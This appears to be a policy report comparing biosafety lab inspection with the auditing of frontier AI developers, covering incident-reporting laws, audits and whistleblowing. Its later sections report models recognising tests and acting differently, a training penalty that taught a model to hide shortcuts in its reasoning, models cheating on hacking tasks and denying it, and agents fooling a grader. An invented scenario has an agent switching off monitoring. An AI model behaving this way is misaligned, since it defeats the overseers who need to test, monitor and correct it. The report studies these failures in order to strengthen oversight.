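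In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connects the investigation to two cases in which AI agents hacked outside organisations. One was the Hugging Face incident, and in the other an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office sent the requests after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

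Christoph describes the office's unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events to report | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; dangerous deception by a model | The same | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment; serious security breaches; infrastructure failures |
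| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
| Power to inspect | None | None | The Commission may evaluate models |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

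### What the public can see of the reports

None of the incident reports developers have filed under these laws appears to be public. California exempts both the reports and the summaries of risks from internal use from its public records law. Cal OES doesn't list on its web page how many reports it has received.

From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, combined report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. Johnson (2025), a reporter for the news site CalMatters, points out that the public still won't learn which models were involved. If only a few companies report incidents, the office may also have to leave out much of the detail to keep them anonymous. New York's first annual report isn't due until 2028.

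In Europe, the code commits the AI Office to applying the AI Act's confidentiality rules to what companies send it. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face incident and separately informed the AI Office. Outsiders can't compare the published account with what OpenAI told the AI Office.

### Federal testing and the bills before Congress

No US federal law requires developers to submit their models for testing. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

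Two events that summer made the framework look less voluntary, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. Developers that saw a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks have a strong reason to cooperate, even if the order calls the arrangement voluntary.

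Outsiders cannot judge how thorough the testing is. The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework. The Select Agent Program is secretive about individual laboratories, but it publishes its rules, its grading scale and its yearly totals.

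Members of Congress have put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer (2026), an AI policy publication, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
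- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

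The SAFE AI Act would do the most to change what outsiders can see. A government tester who receives a finished model 30 days before release learns little about how the company used it in the preceding months. An evaluator based at the company could follow internal use as it happened, unless staff and managers hid the important work. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so evaluators might not arrive until 2028 even if Congress passed the bill soon.

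### Tests by outside organisations

Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments use only public information and products that anyone can buy. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually negotiates an individual contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then strongly influence when the work happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the organisations that audit frontier AI developers. METR tests whether models have dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research looks for scheming and deception, and Irregular tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers also obtain general security certificates, as many software companies do. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone outside checks how a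 whole company is governed or whether it follows its own safety framework. Outsiders also rarely examine how companies use models internally before release.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies whose models it tests. It also has no regulation to enforce, so it needs a developer's agreement for any access beyond the public product. Its latest results, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), come from tests of two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can't run such tests, which are the right way to learn what a model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

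Both models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The newer model's median cost was $168 per run. The network had no deliberately planted weakness, but it had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. So the test doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended company. The institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

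An audit of a frontier AI developer is meant to check the company's safety claims and examine its practices. Outsiders have done much less to examine practices than to check claims. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes one examination of practices, in which three weeks of deep access revealed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. OpenAI then widened the monitoring's coverage.

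### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on what a company's staff feel free to discuss. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the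 dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can share information with an evaluator for good reasons and still break a confidentiality rule. Without the investigation's findings and the messages, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or used it to punish people for being too candid.

SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't fit this kind of case well. It covers people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's rules for developers. They may then inform the Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the authority to investigate.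 That list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR. California's general whistleblower law still applies to other staff and other kinds of report.

An employee who does qualify is fairly well protected. Once she shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must produce an anonymised annual report on employees' disclosures.

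New York's amending bill has no section on whistleblowers. The European code mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture, and only for information that staff share with competent authorities. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter thought existing EU protections had gaps, and recommended that the AI Office open its own reporting channel for AI workers.

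### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits so that readers know how much confidence to place in them. Their four AI Assurance Levels depend largely on how much the auditor has to rely on what the company says.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current audits. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 involve still more independent checking, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out deception by the company about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier developers start with AAL-1 and that the most advanced soon aim for AAL-2. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

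A company could therefore mislead its auditor even if the recommended goal were met. The levels also describe access and confidence, not a measured detection rate. An AAL-2 audit should catch more faults than an AAL-1 audit, but nobody has measured how many more by planting known faults in a developer's systems.

An audit can go out of date within days if the company changes a model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing things, such as governance, in depth, and would return after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover fast-changing things.

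To keep auditors independent, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. They also want a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one for US accounting firms, with the power to revoke their accreditation. The full audit report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or redacted version.

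Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess, insure or certify AI systems, so some of them could gain from a larger audit market. This is a reason to take the proposed oversight of auditors seriously, though it doesn't undermine the argument for audits. The paper's recommendations are still proposals, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an audit at any level.

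### The case for internal auditors

Gomez and colleagues argue for internal auditors, who work for the company but report directly to its board. Banks and listed companies have had internal audit departments for decades. Internal auditors can have continuous access to material that a company would hesitate to show outsiders, such as incident records, monitoring logs and the code that controls access to unreleased models. Their ordinary work covers some of the risks that outside tests miss, especially those from internal use of models before release.

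They divide the work into three layers and compare what each would involve:

| What the auditor examines | Example | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Disruption to releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect its real behaviour | Fast | High | High |
| The systems around it | Whether access controls protect the weights | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
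| Governance | Whether the safety committee can stop a release | Slowly | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. People keep finding new ways to get around a model's safeguards, so last quarter's test may no longer be valid. The rules about who can stop a release change much less often. An audit of the model also can't reveal whether a thief could copy its weights. Gomez and colleagues conclude that a company needs all three layers and could schedule them so they don't all delay the same release.

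A company could employ auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine an internal head of audit with outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues consider the combined version the most flexible, because the company can show its most sensitive material to a few internal staff and let outsiders check the rest. Employees pose less of a security risk than contractors but may find it harder to contradict the company's leaders. Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett (2024), who raises this concern about fast-moving companies still led by their founders. There is reason to share the concern, because laboratories' yearly self-inspections found faults in far fewer areas than the CDC's inspectors did.

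The European code already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or another suitable independent body, that the company manages severe risks adequately. An internal audit function "or equivalent" must support that person, along with external assurance "as appropriate". Companies can therefore largely decide how many auditors they employ and what those auditors may see. An internal auditor's findings would normally stay within the company, so outsiders would learn of a serious fault only if the board disclosed it, an employee reported it or a regulator asked for the file.

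## Which inspection failures carry over to AI developers

Writers on AI regulation have already used laboratory inspection as a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites the Select Agent Program as a rare case of a government requiring approval at the research stage, before there is a product to sell. Later that year, *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared the program with AI regulation in detail.

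### The 2023 comparison

Anderson-Samways and Acharya judged the program broadly positive. Their main evidence was that it had suspended or revoked ten registrations from 2003 through 2016, when about 300 entities were registered. They inferred that the program had made dangerous conduct rarer and that such conduct would otherwise have been common. The three former CDC officials they interviewed all thought that registration worked.

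Their conclusion may well be right, but the ten sanctions are poor evidence for it. Like any count of violations, the number of sanctions depends on the detection rate. Ten sanctions could mean ten serious violators, or fifty if the program caught and punished one in five. Two of the suspensions from those years, at Texas A&M and Dugway, came only after an activist group and a private company exposed the problems. Those suspensions show that the program acts on violations it learns about, but not that its inspectors would have found them.

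The interviews have a similar weakness. One former inspector recalled that the serious problems she knew of at level 4 entities had all led to closures, but she couldn't know about problems that nobody had found.

The same report contains better evidence. Federal rules forbid certain experiments without special approval, such as giving a select agent resistance to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control. From 2014 to 2021 the CDC received 113 requests, of which 20 met the definition of a restricted experiment, and it refused eight. In those eight cases the program stopped a scientist from doing a particular dangerous experiment. The figures don't include scientists who did restricted experiments without requesting approval.

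Based on this history, Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the government could require licences only for developing the highest-risk AI models. The refused experiments support this, because people must ask for a licence first, so less depends on inspectors catching them later. But the regulator has to recognise a dangerous project in advance. In 2010 a National Research Council committee concluded that for decades nobody would be able to predict a pathogen's virulence from its genome reliably enough for regulation. Anderson-Samways and Acharya expect similar trouble predicting an AI model's capabilities, and suggest pausing development where there is too little evidence.

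They also conclude that government inspectors can competently inspect frontier technology companies, given continuous training and outside advice. They base this mostly on inspectors' degrees and the opinions of laboratory staff, since nobody has measured what share of violations the inspectors find. One interviewee complained that some inspectors came straight from university and received five days of training. An AI regulator would also have to compete with much higher private-sector salaries.

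They think checklists suit known dangers with known precautions but miss new ones. They recommend keeping a checklist of AI tests secret and changing it often, because a company could train a model to pass a test it had seen. This advice is sensible, but the program does the opposite for announced visits, using an online system to show laboratories which items inspectors will assess.

Later comparisons have looked at more industries but haven't measured what works either. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations -- AISIs?* (2024) concludes that public bodies need to audit AI companies directly if the risks and uncertainty are comparable to those in nuclear power or aviation, and that this could take hundreds of staff. It leaves the link between a regime's design and its effectiveness to future research. *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity*, by Hadshar, is based on about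 40 hours of work, including interviews with anonymous experts. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) is more critical of the biological model, noting that American research oversight often relies on institutions' own committees and binds only those who take government grants.

### How to test whether a failure carries over

A failure of laboratory inspection should recur at AI developers if its cause is also present there. The grades below are judgements about conditions in December 2026. "Strongly" means the cause is present and little offsets it, "partly" means the cause is present but something substantial offsets it, and "weakly" means the cause is mostly absent.

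A new Illinois law affects several of the grades. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audit requirement starts a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance.

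### Dependence on self-reports

Brazilian animal workers filed forms for only 55% of the accidents they remembered, and Texas A&M kept an infection from the CDC for about a year. The regulator was almost never present, and the people who knew about an incident often thought it trivial or had something to lose by reporting it. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* adds that even when laboratories must record accidents, the information often doesn't reach national authorities.

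This failure carries over strongly to AI developers. The California office that receives incident reports has no power to visit a company, and a report could delay a launch or bring bad publicity. The legal definitions also leave room for doubt. Before reporting that a model deceived them to get around monitoring, staff have to decide that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe. An engineer who saw no harm done could easily dismiss it, as the Brazilian workers dismissed scratches.

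An auditor could compare the company's internal incident log with its official reports, as Canadian inspectors do, but would still miss any incident that nobody wrote down. Outsiders based at the company might learn of more incidents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. Nobody has measured how many more incidents such evaluators would reveal, and a company that brings them in voluntarily can end their access.

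### Rules tied to a list

The Select Agent Program had no reason to inspect the Chicago researcher's work with plague because the strain was exempt. A list of regulated agents is easy to apply, but the hazards change faster than the list does. A former CDC official told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that liability is another reason lists persist. With a checklist, the agency can say the laboratory should have followed it, but if inspectors assess the risk themselves, the agency may be liable when they get it wrong.

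Instead of a list, California uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. So most of that year's Claude models probably fall below California's threshold. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but it wouldn't have to report incidents involving the models below it.

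Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the gap now exists in three states. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it should cover more models, at least until training becomes more efficient again.

Models that a company uses only internally are a smaller gap in oversight than unlisted pathogens. California requires regular summaries of their risks, and Illinois law requires safety frameworks to address them. But the public still learns little about these models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's published charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Anthropic has to publish a risk summary only when it releases a model.

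The failure carries over strongly, and the evidence for any remedy is weak. Rules based on what models can do would match the hazard more closely, but developers run most of the tests themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that this loss doesn't depend on the second stage, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss dangers that the second stage adds.

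Canada and Britain regulate a much wider range of pathogens than the United States, but nobody has published detection rates for their inspectors. The safest approach is probably to apply several thresholds at once and examine a few randomly chosen AI models that fall below all of them.

### Announced visits and paperwork checks

In 2020, the program's inspectors worked mostly from documents and recorded about as many departures per inspection as they did over the next two years. Visits were brief and often announced, and checking a file was easier than learning how people usually worked.

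Biosafety inspection is less strict than some AI researchers have assumed. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) lists biosafety audits, "usually at random times", among the practices that machine learning researchers might borrow, though it warns that other fields may not consistently follow their own norms. In 2021 the program announced all 206 of its inspections in advance.

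Evaluators currently negotiate access with AI developers, so the company knows when they are coming. A compliance audit also encourages paperwork checks, because the auditor compares the company's conduct with a safety framework the company wrote. The audit is easier to pass if the framework's commitments are vague.

But software leaves records. An auditor who arrives in June can ask for the monitoring logs from a random week in February, which the company couldn't have known would be chosen. A laboratory inspector can't go back and watch how a scientist removed her gloves that week. The company could have deleted or altered the logs unless they were stored securely, so this failure partly carries over.

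The remedy is to let auditors choose dates, teams and systems at random after they arrive. There is moderate evidence that unpredictability helps. Unpredictable inspections reduced illegal sales by Chilean fish vendors, but made no detectable difference in surveys of Danish hospitals.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

In the Select Agent Program, some inspectors work for the same agency as the scientists they inspect, though GAO never showed that this made them lenient. AI auditing is closer to the Gujarat system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Those auditors disclosed only about a third of violations.

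Illinois will also have developers hire their own auditors. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. California has begun to create one with two new laws. The first sets up a process for writing audit standards, and the second bars anyone from auditing AI without registering with the state (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Virginia is studying whether to license auditors.

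Registration should keep out people who lack the skills, but it won't stop a skilled auditor from pleasing a client. Gujarat certified and rotated its auditors, and they still filed false reports. The incentive to please clients could be stronger in AI because so few companies are large enough to need an audit, and an auditor that loses one of them may lose much of its income.

This failure carries over to AI developers, and is probably worse there than in laboratories. Its remedy has the best evidence of the seven. The reforms tested in Gujarat, which included random assignment and central payment of auditors, cut false reports of compliance by 80%. But those auditors were measuring pollution, which is simpler than judging an AI developer's safety practices. Random assignment also offers little protection if only three firms can do the work.

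The government could do some of the work instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals for private firms to audit governance and security under public supervision, while a public body tests models for the most serious dangers. Companies may not resist compulsory audits as such. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed one proposal to require them. Agreeing on who would choose and pay the auditor may be harder.

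### Safeguards that outsiders never test

Dugway shipped live anthrax for years because it relied on its own radiation procedure and test for surviving spores. The program left such testing to laboratories. In 2015, the US health department recommended that the government consider independent testing of select agent material. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suspect the department thought Dugway would have found an outsider's result harder to ignore.

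AI developers also rely heavily on their own tests, but outsiders already test some of their safeguards. The best example is METR's work on OpenAI's internal monitoring, after which OpenAI expanded the system's coverage. METR has also investigated how the AI agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. These examinations require the company's consent and cover only a few of its safeguards.

Software tests are also easier to repeat than tests for live spores, each of which used up some of the material. Suppose a company's monitoring system misses one forbidden action in 10,000. A test with 1,000 forbidden actions has about a 90% chance of revealing no misses. An auditor could automate a test with 30,000, which would reduce that chance to 5%. This calculation assumes that the test actions resemble real ones, but a capable attacker would look for cases the designers forgot. Brundage and colleagues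 want auditors to be able to set their own criteria and measures, so that they don't merely confirm the company's choices.

This failure therefore partly carries over to AI developers. The evidence for independent testing comes from individual cases, such as METR's three weeks at OpenAI and GAO's purchases of laboratory equipment under false names. These cases show that independent tests can find faults that routine checks miss, but not what share of all faults those tests find.

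### Many minor findings and few sanctions

From 2019 to 2023, the program's inspectors recorded 3,446 departures from its requirements, but suspensions and revocations remained rare. No federal laboratory had paid a civil fine by 2017, partly because the government would have been paying itself. That reason doesn't apply to AI developers, which are private companies.

The little evidence available also counts against leniency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, a leading company, to withdraw two models, though not in response to an auditor's findings. The failure carries over weakly so far, but this is the least certain of the grades because California's law has been in force for less than a year and the other two states' laws have yet to take effect.

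Weak enforcement could carry over to AI developers if penalties are small. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.6% of that revenue. A government that comes to depend on a company's models may also hesitate to restrict them.

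Before the first important case, states could publish a scale that links the severity of a violation to a penalty. The Select Agent Program has had a severity scale since 2017, but nobody has measured whether it made enforcement fairer. Shimshack and Ward found that an extra fine improved compliance more than an extra inspection did, which supports using penalties, although their evidence comes from pollution control and not from an experiment.

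### Secret findings

The program publishes totals but withholds the reports on individual laboratories, so outsiders can't tell how much its inspectors miss. Security concerns justify some of this secrecy, and they apply to AI too, because a detailed account of a weakness in a company's defences could help someone steal a model.

The secrecy of biosafety inspection partly carries over to AI. Official AI oversight is at least as secretive. California keeps incident reports confidential, and the federal government won't release information about its testing framework. But METR and the UK AI Security Institute publish results that name the company and the model, while the Select Agent Program almost never names a laboratory. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the Illinois bill, also lists requirements for publishing audit results.

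To judge an auditor, readers need to know what the auditor examined and what a second examination found, as well as the audit's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of the quality of audits. There is no direct evidence that these assessments would improve audits. Releasing coded audit records would also let researchers compare auditors, as Feinstein compared nuclear inspectors.

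### The grades together

| Failure | Main cause in laboratories | Carries over | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence on self-reports | Regulator absent; staff see incidents as trivial or fear reporting | Strongly | Compare internal logs with reports; base evaluators on site | Limited: Canadian cases |
| Rules tied to a list | Lists are easy to apply but go out of date | Strongly | Several thresholds, plus random checks below them | Weak: comparisons of rules |
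| Announced visits and paperwork | Short visits; files easier to check than conduct | Partly | Random choice of dates, teams and logs | Moderate: two trials with different results |
| Dependent auditors | Inspectors share an employer with those they inspect | Strongly | Assigned auditors, central payment, re-checks | Strongest: randomised trial in another industry |
| Untested safeguards | Regulator leaves testing to the laboratory | Partly | Independent attempts to defeat safeguards | Limited: individual cases |
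| Few sanctions | Severe penalties kept for extreme cases; government won't fine itself | Weakly | Published penalty scale | Weak: non-experimental studies |
| Secret findings | Security concerns; law permits withholding | Partly | Coded records; public reviews of audit quality | Weak: shown to be possible, not effective |

### One audit from notice to report

The failures also make one another worse. Suppose a large AI developer has its first compulsory audit in Illinois in 2028. The company, its faults and the contract details are invented.

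In January the company asks three audit firms for bids. It chooses the one that wants the fewest staff interviews, partly because its bid is the lowest. The auditor hopes to be hired again next year, so it depends on the company it is supposed to judge.

They then agree on an audit contract that covers the company's two models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It leaves out a newer model that took less computing power to train but is better at hacking, and that engineers use every day inside the company. This is the list problem, and it can happen without anyone breaking a rule.

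Suppose an auditor gives an AI developer six weeks' notice. Managers complete an overdue security review and update training records, which are real improvements. They also suspend an experiment that gives AI agents unusually broad permissions, planning to resume it when the auditors leave. Dugway's staff similarly cut back their work with select agents during inspections.

In March the auditors spend two weeks at the office. They compare the incident log with the reports sent to the state, and the two match. But the previous November, an agent had switched off a monitoring program for an hour. Two engineers discussed it in a chat, decided it had done no harm and never logged it. Because the auditors rely on the log, they don't find out about the incident.

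Next, the auditors look at the monitoring system itself. In the company's own test, the system caught 98 of 100 forbidden actions. The auditors confirm that somebody ran the test and signed the results, but they don't run their own. The company had used the kinds of action that the system was designed to catch, and the system would have caught only 60 of 100 less familiar ones.

The auditors record 13 minor findings, such as a missing signature, and one serious one: a former employee kept access to a model's weights for nine days. The company sees the draft and may correct factual errors, which is a reasonable precaution. It also removes the access and persuades the auditors to describe the problem as resolved. The Attorney General sees one serious fault, already corrected, and decides not to sue.

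The published summary describes the company as compliant, with minor exceptions. It omits the newer model, because the contract excluded it, and doesn't disclose that the auditors relied on the company's own test. The company had five serious problems: the excluded model, the postponed experiment, the unlogged incident, the weak monitoring and the former employee's access. The auditors found only the last. A reader of the summary can't distinguish this company from one whose only serious problem was the former employee's access.

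Now suppose the state assigns and pays the auditor, who may examine any model and choose which weeks of system logs to read. The auditor can then examine the excluded model and read logs from before the notice, which show the agents' broad permissions. If the auditor happens to choose the right week in November, the logs also show the missing hour of monitoring. An independent test with unfamiliar actions reveals that the monitoring system is weak.

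A second team could repeat part of the work a few days later without seeing the first team's findings. If the second team found an unlogged incident that the first had not, the state would have direct evidence that its auditors had missed something.

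## Where AI developers differ from containment laboratories

An AI model may behave differently during a test, while anthrax spores are the same whether or not an inspector is watching. This and other differences make AI developers harder to audit than laboratories, though a few differences make them easier.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions about whether the record came from a test. The record's score was the share of "test" answers.

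The researchers then estimated how often a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect recognition 100%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than that company's older ones. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer Anthropic's strongest model. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

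Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. But a model could pretend not to recognise a test, which would make the figures too low. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a company's actual traffic.

Models sometimes mention that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Models that don't write out their reasoning do it less than 1% of the time, so the lack of a mention isn't evidence that a model hasn't recognized a test.

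Recognising a test distorts the result only if the model then acts differently. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* reports that beliefs about oversight affected whether DeepSeek v4 Pro took illegitimate shortcuts. Other researchers have altered the internal signals associated with test awareness and seen safety-related behaviour change. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that a simulation has no real victims.

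Surprise visits help against laboratory staff who tidy up for inspectors, but they won't stop a model from recognizing a test, because the clues are in the test itself. Auditors need more realistic tests. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having a different model write a new one. When Li and colleagues tried this, the original model's style still affected the scores after they had replaced nine messages.

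### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In October 2026, Google disclosed that a training penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) had mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any released model.

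Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number grew by 26%, in line with the signs. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have concluded that it had greatly improved.

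Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a similar result from OpenAI in 2025. After researchers penalised a model's reasoning, the model used tricks less often but stopped mentioning them. In the same research, a monitor that read both the model's reasoning and its actions caught 95% of one kind of trick, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the actions. Even without such a penalty, the reasoning can be incomplete. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it changed its answer to match a hidden hint, mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

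A laboratory that punishes people for reporting accidents can likewise end up with fewer reports and just as many accidents. But a technician knows what happened and decides to keep quiet, out of fear or because the accident seems trivial. Training makes penalised words rarer by adjusting the numbers inside a model, which requires neither fear nor a decision, so legal protection like Canada's can't help. The remedy is to avoid penalising the model's reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the incident to explain why Google does this.

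Google could also compare the result with a similar run in which the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, where mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. A laboratory can't make this kind of comparison, because it can't repeat a past year under a more lenient manager.

Anonymous surveys revealed many accidents that laboratory workers had never reported, but questioning models may be less productive. When the UK AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking tasks, all five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Models can sometimes report one another, though. In one experiment, 100 AI agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to fool the grader, and the trick spread within 27 minutes, but about a quarter of the agents reported it (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents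 cheated. Then other agents told on them*).

### Fast change, few standards and few experts

AI developers make a major release about every 110 days, according to an estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite. At that pace, a three-year certificate like a laboratory's would span about ten releases. A laboratory also needs approval before it adds a room or a pathogen, whereas an AI developer can usually change a model without seeking approval.

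Auditors' methods can also become less effective. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which drew on 25 expert interviews, concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. By December, AISI's tests had found that several properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some of them faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

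A laboratory inspector can check whether air flows into a level 3 room and whether its exhaust filters have passed certification. AI auditors have few settled requirements of this kind. Even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are nascent, according to Brundage and colleagues. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and have limits that researchers poorly understand.

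Li and colleagues found that the choice of questions, and of the models that wrote the sample conversations, could distort the results by more than the real difference between models. Two competent auditors could therefore measure the same thing and disagree.

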